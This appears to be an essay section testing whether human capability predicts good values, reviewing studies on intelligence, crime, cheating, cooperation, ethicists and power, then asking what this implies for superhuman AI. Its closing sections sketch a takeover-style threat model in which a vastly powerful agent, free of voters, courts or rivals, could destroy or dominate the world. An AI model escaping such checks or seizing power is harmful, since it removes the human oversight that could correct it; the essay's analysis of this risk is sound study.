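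The difference in scoring seems the most likely main cause of the conflict, because it can reverse the result even if the people studied do not differ. Scoring either data set the other way would be an easy check. If the conflict disappeared, we would still have to decide which score matters for alignment. Relative priorities matter when values conflict, for example when an official must choose between obeying an order and protecting a prisoner. But when a moral value competes with something the questionnaire left out, such as money or a quiet life, its absolute strength matters. Someone whose strongest moral concern is kindness may still not be kind if none of her moral concerns is very strong.

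### The limits of self-report

The most encouraging result comes from a smaller study of 759 people, in which intelligence had a correlation of about 0.29 with self-reported prosocial behaviour, meaning how much people say they help, share and cooperate. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.35, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. But this is one study, and its correlation is well above nearly all of those in the meta-analyses. Part of the correlation may also reflect competence rather than kindness. Someone who is good at mathematics gets asked to help with more homework, and will truthfully report helping more often without being any kinder than people who aren't asked.

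Another problem is that people are describing themselves, and they may not do so accurately. For intelligence, we can compare people's opinions of themselves with their test scores. Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Freund and Kasten in which the correlation was only about 0.33. Nobody has an equally good test of kindness, but there is no obvious reason to think that people judge their own kindness much better.

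Inaccuracy of this sort could hide a real link. Suppose self-reported compassion also had a correlation of just 0.33 with real compassion, and the errors had nothing to do with intelligence. A true correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and compassion would then show up in questionnaires as 0.09, about what Anglim and colleagues found with the Big Five Aspect Scales. This is probably the best argument an optimist has for thinking that the meta-analyses underestimate the link. But the same correction would change the -0.07 for altruism to -0.21, and it would raise the top of the confidence interval for agreeableness as a whole only from 0.02 to 0.06.

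The errors may well be related to intelligence, though, because more intelligent people are probably better at recognizing which answers look good. Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schilling and colleagues of real and simulated job applications, where people have an obvious motive to look good. It found a correlation of 0.06 between intelligence and agreeableness, instead of zero. If self-flattery accounted for a quarter of the variation in compassion scores and had a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence, it would produce a correlation of 0.10 between those scores and intelligence, even if actual compassion were unrelated to intelligence.

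The bias can also run the other way and hide part of any link between ability and kindness. People judge themselves against those around them, and able people often spend their days with other able people. If abler people really were kinder, a doctor with devoted colleagues might modestly call herself average while being much kinder than most of the population. Abler people seem to be less modest overall, though more modest in some samples. Stanek and Ones give a correlation of -0.13 between modesty and general mental ability, excluding Project Talent.

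### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Random error makes correlations look smaller than they are. If you take a questionnaire on a bad day and tick a few boxes carelessly, your score moves away from your real character, and across thousands of people this blurs any pattern. Researchers can correct for it if they know how reliable each test is, meaning what share of the variation in its scores isn't random noise:

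corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Anglim and colleagues put the average reliability at 0.88 for tests of general intelligence, 0.85 for broad personality traits such as agreeableness, and 0.77 for narrower traits such as compassion. Correcting for measurement error therefore multiplies the correlation between intelligence and a narrow trait by about 1.2. Their correlation for compassion changes from 0.10 to 0.12, and their correlation for altruism from -0.07 to about -0.09. If the study of 759 people used similarly reliable tests, its correlation of 0.29 would become about 0.35.

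Stanek and Ones's 0.26 already includes this correction. With the same reliabilities, the raw figure would be about 0.21, so comparing 0.26 directly with the uncorrected numbers in the table above slightly exaggerates the disagreement. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how closely two traits are related, but the raw figure is more useful to an employer who has only the actual test scores.

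The correction only deals with random noise. It doesn't account for people flattering themselves or for a scale measuring the wrong thing, and if intelligent people flatter themselves more, it makes the resulting false link bigger. A correlation of zero stays zero after the correction. Neither meta-analysis corrected for narrow ranges of ability. Doing so would also have raised the correlations somewhat, though Anglim and colleagues think the effect is probably small.

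### What range of r the evidence supports

These studies suggest that the correlation between intelligence and self-described kindness or honesty in the general population is between about -0.1 and 0.1. The best single guess is very close to zero, because the largest and most varied datasets show this for agreeableness, and the correlation for honesty-humility is hardly different. For compassion alone, a small positive correlation of around 0.05 to 0.1 is reasonable if one gives some weight to Project Talent and the Big Five Aspect Scales, but the results for altruism count against this.

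Some studies find higher correlations, from 0.2 to 0.3, and these may be right for some populations or some kinds of helping. But using 0.26 as the general figure means relying on data from American teenagers in 1960. At a correlation of 0.1, the more able of two people picked at random is the kinder one about 53% of the time, and at -0.1 about 47%.

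## Intelligence and conduct: crime, honesty and cooperation

Intelligence correlates with some kinds of behavior, but hardly at all with how kind or honest people say they are. The correlation is clearest for violent crime, which is also the strongest evidence for the first premise of the human analogy.

### Violent crime in Sweden

Military service was compulsory for Swedish men until 2007, and conscripts took an intelligence test at about 18. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. Scores were on a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Violent offences included assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual crimes.

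Among men with a full brother in the data, 6.6% had at least one violent conviction. The convicted men's average score was 3.9, compared with 5.2 for the others, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. Conviction rates rose as scores fell across the whole scale.

Frisell and colleagues used a probit model, which assumes that men's tendency to offend is normally distributed and that a man is convicted once his tendency passes some threshold. Each extra point on the test lowered the tendency by 0.19. That implies conviction rates of about 11% for men one standard deviation below average in ability and about 2.5% for men one standard deviation above.

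The correlation (r) between ability and the underlying tendency is about -0.34. (With the yes-or-no record it is only about -0.18, because so few men have a conviction.) A correlation of -0.34 means that the abler of two men picked at random has the weaker tendency about 61% of the time. This is a much stronger link than the meta-analyses found between intelligence and agreeableness or honesty.

### Detection, need and family background

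Frisell and colleagues think differences in detection explain part of their result, because less able offenders may be easier to identify, more truthful, and worse at handling interrogations and trials. They also cite earlier research in which low ability had much the same link with self-reported delinquency as with official records, which counts against this explanation. But self-reports don't fully solve the problem, because someone who confesses readily to the police may also answer a survey more candidly.

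Differences in detection are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If men one standard deviation above and below average in ability were equally violent, the less able men would have to be more than four times as likely to be convicted for it. That is hard to believe about assault, because the victim has usually seen the attacker and often knows him. It is more plausible for embezzlement, so we can learn little about clever fraudsters from the Swedish figures.

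Abler people may have less need of crime because they tend to earn more, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason they commit less of it. If it were, robbers should score much lower than men who commit assault, since assault rarely makes anyone richer. The average scores were 3.6 for robbery and 3.8 for assault. Growing up poor doesn't explain much either. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town, the coefficient only moved from -0.19 to -0.18. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a study of more than 650,000 Finns that compared siblings, found no causal effect of childhood family income on arrests for violent crime. But neither of these family income results is about the offender's own finances as an adult, and the Swedish study left out theft and burglary, where need probably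 matters more.

Family background could also cause both low ability and violence. Neglectful parents, for example, might hold back a boy's reasoning and teach him to hit people. Brothers who grow up together share much of this background, so Frisell and colleagues checked whether the more able brother was still less likely to have a conviction.

| | Coefficient among men in general | Coefficient between brothers | Expected between brothers if family background played no part |
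|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | -0.18 | -0.16 | -0.16 to -0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | -0.18 | -0.13 | -0.16 to -0.17 |
| Full brothers | -0.19 | -0.10 | -0.14 to -0.17 |

The last column accounts for luck in test scores. Brothers resemble each other in ability, so luck makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores than it does for unrelated people. Comparing brothers would therefore shrink the coefficient somewhat even if family background had no influence. The range assumes a test reliability of 0.8 to 0.9.

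Among full brothers, about 60 to 70% of the expected link between intelligence and conviction remains, so shared background seems to explain roughly a third of it. With a coefficient of -0.10, men one standard deviation below average in intelligence have a conviction rate of about 8%, compared with about 4% for men one standard deviation above.

This still doesn't show that intelligence itself prevents violence. Full brothers differ in many of their genes, and Frisell and colleagues point out that their method can't remove the effect of traits that run in families about as strongly as intelligence does, such as impulsivity. An impulsive boy may rush through the army test and also get into more fights. Bad behavior could also lower test scores, since a boy who skips school to make trouble learns less and may not try hard on the test.

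### Cheating when nobody can check

A person may avoid assault only because it is risky, without caring about the victim. Some cheating experiments remove nearly all the risk. In *Clever enough to tell the truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2025) had 427 Israeli soldiers each roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported earned the soldier another half-hour of early release from the base on Thursday afternoon. Soldiers with higher military entrance scores reported more honestly.

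This is good evidence for the optimist. Intelligence doesn't help anyone roll a six, so the abler soldiers had as much reason to lie as the others, and nobody could prove that any particular soldier had lied. But the abler soldiers may have been more careful of their reputations, because an army base is less anonymous than a laboratory and a soldier with good prospects has more to lose from suspicion.

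Other cheating experiments have produced conflicting results, and *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes the evidence on ability as ambiguous. Less able children cheated more in one study of schoolwork, but more able people cheated more in a laboratory tournament with audits, in real exams in an undergraduate psychology course, and in a repeated classroom trivia quiz.

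More intelligent students do tend to cheat less at school and university. *Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school* cites two meta-analyses that put the correlation between intelligence and academic dishonesty at about -0.2. But the explanation that able people have less need to cheat is most convincing here, because a pupil who already knows the answers gains nothing by copying her neighbour's. She may also be better at foreseeing that she could be suspended.

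Lying also seems to take some mental effort. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports three experiments in which people had to remember strings of up to eleven letters while reporting private die rolls, and those with more to remember tended to be more honest. If lying uses up mental capacity, abler people should find it easier, so the soldiers' ability can't have made them honest by making lies harder to tell.

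### Cooperation in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used a version that paid each player 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, each player got a new partner.

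The players were British university students. They took an intelligence test, and two days later they played for 45 minutes in groups of only higher scorers or only lower scorers. Nobody told them how the groups had been chosen.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. After that, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80 and 90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40%. Much of the difference arose because low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting earned them two extra points immediately, but their partner tended to stop cooperating afterwards. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. In another game, where breaking off cooperation brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated quickly and kept it up.

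The high scorers did not appear to have nicer motives. In a questionnaire afterwards, high and low scorers were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it felt nice. The high scorers also didn't seem to take advantage of the low scorers. When the two groups played together, both cooperated more over time, and their earnings converged.

Proto and colleagues then cut the chance of another round to 50%. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions, where it rose. The researchers conclude that more intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators. One session in four is hard to dismiss as an anomaly, but if intelligence made people cooperate whatever the circumstances, cooperation should have risen in the other three too.

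Cooperation can still be rewarded in the shorter game, but it is riskier. Suppose a partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. In the longer game, always cooperating with this partner earns 192 points on average and always defecting earns 125. In the shorter game, the totals are 96 and 75. If the partner always defects, then in either game, opening with cooperation and then defecting earns 13 points less than always defecting. So if all partners are of one kind or the other, opening with cooperation is worthwhile when at least 16% of them are cooperators in the longer game, and at least 38% in the shorter game.

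Proto and colleagues also grouped players by agreeableness in some sessions. The more agreeable players cooperated about 10% more in the first round, but the difference shrank as they gained experience. The more intelligent players cooperated no more than others at the start, but much more by the end. If more intelligent people cooperated because they were kinder, we would expect them to start out more cooperative, as the agreeable players did.

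In a follow-up, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In a game where each player preferred a different way of coordinating but the difference in payoffs was small, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

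### Trusting people and repaying their trust

In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. When strangers play only once, the sender is betting that the receiver will return enough to make sending worthwhile, but the receiver only loses money by returning any. The game is therefore a good way to separate judgment of other people from generosity.

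*To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) reports two studies of how behaviour in trust games relates to cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting answer before accepting it. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection sent more money but were not significantly more likely to repay trust. This held regardless of how much they cared about fair shares or disliked risk.

An experiment by Burks and colleagues, which Proto and colleagues describe, is a little more encouraging. People with higher intelligence scores again sent more. As receivers, they returned more than others did when the sender had been generous, and less when the sender had been stingy. Repaying a generous stranger brings no future benefit in a one-off game, so this looks like a real but conditional commitment to fairness.

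Giving money to someone who can't respond is an even simpler test. *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* discusses research by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people divided money in two games. In one, the recipient could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and in the other the recipient had to accept it. People with a thicker dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control, gave much less when the recipient had no choice. Brain thickness is a poor substitute for an intelligence score, but the result gives us reason to doubt that more mental control makes people more generous.

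Trust also depends on experience. In *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026), Chris Dawson of the University of Bath analyzed data on 24,140 adults in the United Kingdom. More intelligent people were more trusting, but the university reports that the effect was about half as large among those who had disadvantaged childhoods. Dawson also found that the link was much weaker in lower-income countries than in rich ones.

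The study described in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit* (Petrova, 2026) measured trust with a single survey question about whether most people can be trusted. It defined disadvantage as at least two of four hardships by the age of 14, such as unemployed parents or a home without two parents. The study therefore measured participants' beliefs about other people rather than their own conduct, and people who trust others can still act dishonestly.

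Dawson's explanation is that able people in stable surroundings learn that trusting others tends to benefit them, while those in harsher places have fewer chances to learn this. He also suggests that lasting stress and anxiety could limit how people use their abilities in social life. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it measured ability only in adulthood, after childhood had affected it. But if trust depends partly on judging whether others will act well, it makes sense that intelligence would raise it most where people usually do.

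### Professors of ethics

General intelligence may be the wrong ability to test, since someone can be good at puzzles and never think about right and wrong. Moral questions are the job of ethics professors, so if skill in moral reasoning improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues.

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures of how ethicists and other philosophers behave, such as voting, replying to students' emails, paying conference fees and leaving rubbish behind in meeting rooms. In about 18,000 observations, ethicists broke the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from ethicists behaving 1.5 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse, so any overall effect on these measures is probably tiny.

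Ethicists did have stricter opinions. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, but a promised donation didn't make them more likely to answer a survey. Two-thirds of ethicists said they gave at least 3% of their income, compared with 42% of other philosophers, though 63% of professors outside philosophy said the same. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the people they surveyed a $10 donation to charity for replying. The response rate among ethicists was 59% with or without the promise, while among other philosophers it was 67% with the promise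 and 59% without.

These are mostly small matters, and some of the norms are controversial. Ethicists might behave much better in a real crisis, or be gentler with their children. Self-selection could also hide a benefit. If people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to study ethics, studying it could improve their conduct and still leave them only average. Since everyone in the comparison was an academic, the results can't show how conduct varies with ability in the whole population.

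These findings about ethicists are still a problem for anyone who thinks that better moral reasoning reliably leads to better behaviour. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) cautiously treat their findings as a challenge to the view that intellectual reasoning has great power over moral conduct. In Myers and Everett's terms, ethicists seem to have more moral competence than their colleagues without noticeably more moral motivation.

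### Better values or a better grasp of consequences

People can behave well because they care about others, or because they see that it will benefit them. Both motives usually produce the same conduct, so the informative cases are those where behaving well doesn't benefit the person.

| Conduct | Link with ability | Does it usually pay to behave well? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding violent crime | Clear, though partly due to family background and probably detection | Yes |
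| Not cheating at school | Modest | Often, and able pupils have less need to cheat |
| Cooperating in a longer repeated game | Large after some practice | Yes |
| Trusting other people | Positive, but weaker after a hard childhood | Often, in stable places |
| Cooperating in a shorter repeated game | Little or none in most sessions | Only if enough partners cooperate |
| Repaying trust in a one-off game | None in some studies, conditional in another | No |
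| Being honest when nobody can check | Positive among Israeli soldiers | No |

Most of this fits the view that able people are better at working out what is good for them. Ability is most clearly linked to good conduct where good conduct is rewarded, and the link mostly weakens or disappears as the reward does. This view would also explain why intelligence can predict violent convictions fairly well but has almost no correlation with how kind people say they are.

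The best evidence that abler people have better values is the soldiers' honesty, along with the able receivers who repaid generous strangers. An optimist can also argue that foreseeing consequences is part of being good. A man who realizes that one punch could kill someone is less likely to throw it, but only if he doesn't want to kill anyone. If nearly everyone has that much decency, abler people will do less harm, even apart from self-interest, because they foresee more of it.

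I.Q. could also improve people's behaviour without improving their goals, by helping them stick to what they have decided to do. The low scorers in the prisoner's dilemma gave the same reasons for cooperating as the high scorers but were worse at following through.

The self-interested explanation fits more of the results, but the last two probably account for some of them, particularly those on violence, which people often commit in anger and later regret. But none of the three explanations requires abler people to have better values. Foresight and consistency lead to good conduct in people who are already decent, but they could also make a malicious person more dangerous. Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies in which higher intelligence went with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities.

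## The most capable and most powerful people

The second premise of the human analogy is that capability and good values are strongly correlated among the most capable and most powerful people. Psychologists have tested very few such people, so we can either extrapolate from the pattern in ordinary people or look at the few studies that exist.

### Four standard deviations above average

Consider someone four standard deviations above average in ability. That is an IQ of 160, which about one person in 31,600 reaches. Suppose that ability and alignment jointly follow the normal distribution, and that average alignment rises in a straight line with ability. In standard deviations, this person's expected alignment is 4r, and people of the same ability vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 - r²). Therefore

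chance of below-average alignment = Φ(-4r / √(1 - r²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. At r = 0.26, the expected alignment is 1.04 and the remaining spread is 0.97. To be worse than the average person, someone this able has to fall 1.08 spreads short of expectations, and 14% do.

| r | Expected alignment, in standard deviations | Chance of below-average alignment | Chance of being four standard deviations above average in alignment too |
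|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 31,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 34% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.26 | 1.04 | 14% | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 1 in 96 |

An r of 0.5 would support optimism strongly, but an r of 0.1 would barely support it. In questionnaires on kindness and honesty, r is between about -0.1 and 0.1, and the 0.26 comes almost entirely from one survey of American teenagers. At -0.1, the chance of below-average alignment would be 66%. The Swedish figures on violence are more encouraging. With their correlation of -0.34, a man this able would have only a 7% chance of an above-average tendency to violent crime.

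Even among people this able, a modest correlation barely narrows the range of likely characters. At r = 0.26, their characters would vary only 3% less than those of the whole population. The middle 95% of people with an IQ of 160 would range from worse than four-fifths of the population to better than all but one person in 600. The economist Garett Jones writes in *Hive Mind* that almost every case is an exception to a trend, with about half turning out better than predicted and half worse.

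The last column of the table shows how rarely people are extreme on both of two correlated traits. At r = 0.26, our person's ability accounts for only about one of the four standard deviations needed for exceptional goodness. The other three have to come from upbringing, temperament, luck and everything else that shapes character. The kindest person in a large city is therefore probably above average in ability but far less able than the city's cleverest resident. Someone who chose a ruler purely for ability would be very unlikely to get an exceptionally good person.

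### How little the data constrain the top

These figures assume that the pattern continues where researchers have almost no data. Of the 700,514 Swedish conscripts, only about 22 should be four standard deviations above the mean, and the army's nine-point scale couldn't identify them because its top score is only two standard deviations above the mean. The 162,636 people in the meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues should include about five such people.

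A correlation can also stay almost the same when the pattern no longer holds among the most capable people. Suppose the correlation between ability and alignment is 0.26 in the whole population, but then the alignment of everyone more than three standard deviations above average in ability drops to an average of two standard deviations below the mean. Only one person in 740 is that able, so the overall correlation would fall only to about 0.25, a change no psychologist would notice in an ordinary sample. Likewise, the most capable people could all be exceptionally good without raising the correlation much.

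Another problem is that an IQ score is really a rank, because test designers convert raw scores to fit a normal curve. The step from 145 to 160 may not add as much ability as the step from 100 to 115, so a linear trend in one part of the scale may not continue in another.

### Offenders with very high IQs

James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, has done most of the research on highly intelligent offenders. He asked 465 people with IQs of 130 or more whether they had committed any of 72 offences. According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, they reported higher rates than a control group for 50 of the 72, including arson, fraud and kidnapping.

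*Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) covers eight violent offences. More of the high-IQ group than of the 756 controls reported committing them, and the group reported more offences and arrests but fewer convictions. Among offenders, those with higher IQs also reported more robberies, homicides and kidnappings over their lifetimes. This looks like the reversal that pessimists expect, along with a greater ability to avoid conviction.

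But the way Oleson recruited people makes the comparison hard to trust. Oleson's *Criminal Genius* slides (2016) list three sources for the high-IQ group: a society that admits only the top 0.1%, elite universities, and prisons in the United States and Britain. He recruited no prisoners for the control group, so some excess of serious crime among the high scorers was inevitable. People who join a very selective IQ society may also be unusual in other ways, such as feeling isolated or liking to shock people. Oleson estimated some of the IQ scores himself from clues such as education and occupation.

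The controls were not typical either. Their mean IQ was 115.4, against 148.7 for the high-IQ group, so the study compares able people with extremely able ones and provides little evidence about the large difference in crime between people of low and average ability. The list of violent offences also includes attempted suicide and carrying a concealed weapon, which need not harm anyone else. Nobody could check the confessions, including one man's claim that he had committed more than a dozen unsolved murders.

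The share of people who had ever committed a white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points for every ten points of IQ. Some of these offences were trivial, such as copying copyrighted material, and others, such as trading on privileged information, were possible only for people with good jobs. So the trend may be due more to opportunity than to character.

Perhaps more worryingly, Quartz reports that some interviewees thought ordinary people should follow conventional rules but that they themselves needn't, because their own analysis of right and wrong was at least as good. Intelligence might make such a view easier to defend to oneself and others. Interviews with volunteers can't show how common the view is among able people.

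Much better evidence comes from a Finnish study of men born in 1987, *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2015). It compared the men's reasoning scores with official crime records and found mostly straight-line relationships, which curved somewhat at the very lowest and very highest levels of ability. The psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, puts the sample at more than 20,000 and says that offending levelled off, or even rose slightly, at the highest IQs. Schwartz told Quartz that crime at the top was still "much, much lower" than among men with very low IQs.

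We should expect crime rates to level off somewhat at high ability even if ability keeps reducing the tendency to offend, because the rates can't fall below zero. In the model that Frisell and colleagues fitted to the Swedish data, conviction rates fall by more than eight percentage points between one standard deviation below average ability and one above. Between two and four standard deviations above, they fall by less than one point, from 0.9% to 0.1%. A real rise in crime at the top would be harder to explain this way, but only about 27 of the Finnish men should be more than three standard deviations above average, so a few offenders could make the rate appear to rise. The records also cover only ages 15 to 21, when hardly anyone is in a position to commit corporate fraud.

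For ordinary crime, then, the optimist can reasonably say that the link continues to about two standard deviations above average and probably flattens after that. This conclusion is less secure for crimes that need great skill or high office, because police records are least reliable for those.

### What people do with power over others

Power can make people dangerous, as well as ability. A mediocre general can do more damage than a brilliant librarian, so we also need to know how people behave when others are at their mercy. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, using versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others have no say.

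The researchers randomly made 162 students at a Swiss business school leaders of either one or three followers, who were in the same room but didn't know which leader was deciding for them. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and made their followers lose 180 in total. Taking more always reduced the total payout, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

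The chance that a leader chose one of the harmful options rose with both the number of followers and the number of options:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In another experiment, with 168 leaders, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the harmful option, and the leaders heard this result before they played. They then made five decisions in each of three stages. Some leaders, chosen at random, got two more followers after the first stage and the very harmful option after the second. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed harming followers, 47% of those with little power never harmed them in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power.

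In a study of business students, leaders who scored higher on the honesty scale of a HEXACO questionnaire made fewer harmful choices at the start. But more power led them to take more, and the honesty score made no clear difference to the size of this effect. The effect was largest in leaders with high testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues also gave the students a short intelligence test, but they don't name intelligence among the traits that predicted how a leader's choices changed. The students probably didn't differ much in ability, so the study could easily have missed a weak protective effect of intelligence.

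It's less clear that power changed anybody's character. To gain 50 points, a leader with three followers had to take 20 from each, while a leader with one follower had to take 60 from that person. Many people would find the smaller individual loss easier to excuse. The fourth option also tripled a leader's maximum gain, and most of the rise in harmful choices in the longer experiment came when that option became available. Someone who wouldn't cheat a classmate for one dollar might do it for three without any change in their values.

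Either way, people's good behaviour when they had little power was a poor guide to what they did with more. The sums were real but small, averaging about $59 for a leader in the longer experiment, and taking a few dollars from a fellow student is far less serious than starving a province. But if fewer than one in five leaders kept to their own standard when so little was at stake, it's hard to be confident that people would behave well for a much bigger prize.

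### Selfish people who seek power

Outside the laboratory, powerful people may behave badly because selfish people are more likely to seek power. Suppose one person in ten is ruthless, and ruthless people are three times as likely as others to reach high office. A quarter of officeholders will then be ruthless, even if holding office changes no one. Bendahan and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their experiment by assigning power at random, but random assignment is almost impossible for a real office such as a presidency.

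Hereditary monarchs come closest to a group of powerful people who didn't have to compete for the job on merit or cunning. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, finds that European states from the tenth to the eighteenth century did much better under more able monarchs. Royal families chose heirs by birth regardless of ability, and centuries of inbreeding made rulers' ability vary partly by chance, so it is more plausible that the rulers' ability caused the success.

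That is good evidence that a ruler's capability matters, but much weaker evidence that able kings were kind. A king who conquers his neighbour's richest province strengthens his own state but may harm the people of that province. Historical ratings of royal character are also suspect. *An "American Galton"* (2025) recounts that Frederick Adams Woods, who pioneered this kind of research, was a eugenicist who wanted to show that heredity determines both intelligence and morality.

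Power can make people more or less selfish, depending on their values. Bendahan and colleagues cite two studies that found this. In a study by DeCelles and colleagues, people who felt powerful acted more selfishly if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfishly if it mattered a great deal. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh found that power led people who keep count of favours to look after themselves, but led people who care about others' needs to take more responsibility for others.

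On this view, power gives people more freedom to act on aims they already have. A new minister can use her power to build the clinics she always wanted if she is generous, or to punish her old colleagues if she is vindictive. Mead and colleagues (2018) also stress that not everyone misuses power. They suspect that power corrupts some people mainly by increasing their sense of entitlement.

The behaviour of the honest leaders in the Swiss experiment counts against the hope that good people can be trusted with power. But honesty isn't the same as caring about others' needs, so the results don't directly conflict. A sceptic might say that many experiments in this field only ask people to remember or imagine being powerful, and that experiments with real money are more trustworthy.

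 Bendahan and colleagues make the same complaint, and add that participants in such exercises may guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

If power mostly frees people to follow their existing aims, it makes good values more important without making them more common. These experiments don't suggest that the link between ability and kindness gets stronger as people gain power.

### Reach as well as intent

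The risk from an agent depends on how much harm it could do as well as on how likely it is to mean harm:

expected harm = chance of ill intent × harm done if the intent is ill

Suppose a minor official has a 10% chance of being corrupt and could ruin 100 people. His expected harm is 10 people ruined. A more capable official has only a 5% chance of being corrupt but could ruin 1,000 people, so her expected harm is 50. She is more trustworthy than he is but also more dangerous, because her greater capability halves the chance of corruption while multiplying the possible harm by ten.

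Even a correlation of 0.5 between ability and good values would not offset the greater reach of a head of government. Suppose we count the worst-aligned tenth of the population as ill-intentioned, and compare a person of average ability with someone four standard deviations above average. The more able person is about half as likely to be ill-intentioned if the correlation is 0.1, about 11 times less likely if it is 0.26, and about 900 times less likely if it is 0.5. But a head of government can affect millions of times as many people as an ordinary citizen can.

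Greater reach lets people do more good as well as more harm. The more capable official has a 95% chance of being honest, and may help far more people than her predecessor did. Capable people also cause fewer accidents, and an incompetent doctor can kill patients despite meaning well. These benefits could outweigh the extra risk when mistakes are reversible and voters can remove a bad official. They are much less reassuring if one failure could be permanent, because nobody would be left to benefit from a better-intentioned agent later.

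### Bigger rockets

Some skeptics think that extending the human pattern to superhuman machines is too silly to need a detailed answer, and they use rockets to explain why. Large rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones that new companies build, so size and safety are correlated. Yet nobody would build a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V and trust it to fly safely without testing it.

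The usual reply is that we know why bigger rockets are safer. Their explosions cost more, so engineers spend more on testing them. Nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains, so testing can't explain why clever people commit fewer crimes. If the link between capability and good values in people has some other cause, it might continue well beyond the human range, and skeptics need to explain why it wouldn't.

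The reply is right that the rocket analogy can't show that the link between capability and good values in people will break. But we can predict that the rocket pattern will fail when someone builds a big rocket and skips the tests, because we know what causes the pattern. If we don't know what causes the link in people, we can't tell which conditions it needs, so we have less reason to extend it to new cases.

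The rocket comparison also exaggerates the jump in capability, because developers usually test intermediate systems before reaching one a hundred times more capable. But testing helps only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, and the Swiss students' behaviour suggests that how people act under weak temptation is a poor guide to how they act under strong temptation.

### An ordinary person with vast power

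People debating AI often ask what would happen if an ordinary, decent person suddenly gained nearly unlimited power, perhaps because someone copied her mind into a computer and let her improve it. Optimists think humanity would probably survive, because most people don't want everyone else dead and power wouldn't give them a reason to start wanting it. Optimists also expect her to be careful about altering her own mind, just as most people would refuse a pill that would turn them into murderers.

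One optimist supposes, as a deliberately high guess, that 300 million people would destroy the world if they could. That leaves about 96% of humanity who wouldn't, and the optimist argues that a method of building AI that worked 96% of the time over billions of trials would look very promising. But a 4% chance of extinction is terrible odds for a decision we can make only once, and if 20 randomly chosen people each gained the power to destroy the world, the chance that at least one would use it would be about 53%.

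Pessimists doubt that the decent majority of people are as safe as they seem. People who clear a rainforest kill the animals in it because they want farmland, and hardly any of them hate the animals. Optimists answer that whole economies drive this clearing, and that a single person would care far more about other people than a logging company cares about animals. That seems right for people she knows, but less certain for strangers who are in the way of something she badly wants.

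Her values might also change without a pill. In the Swiss experiment, 96% of the leaders said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't take the harmful option, and most of them later took it. A person with unlimited power would also face no voters, courts or rivals. People who behave well partly because they depend on others might behave differently once they no longer do.

A very powerful person could also do terrible harm with good intentions. If she were sure she knew how everyone should live, she might forbid them to live any other way. Or she could destroy a great deal by misunderstanding a technology that no human has used before.

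Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "safe". It's quite plausible that most people wouldn't kill everyone, but much less plausible that most would rule well for centuries if nobody could stop them. No experiment has come close to these conditions, so confident answers on either side rest mainly on intuitions about human nature.

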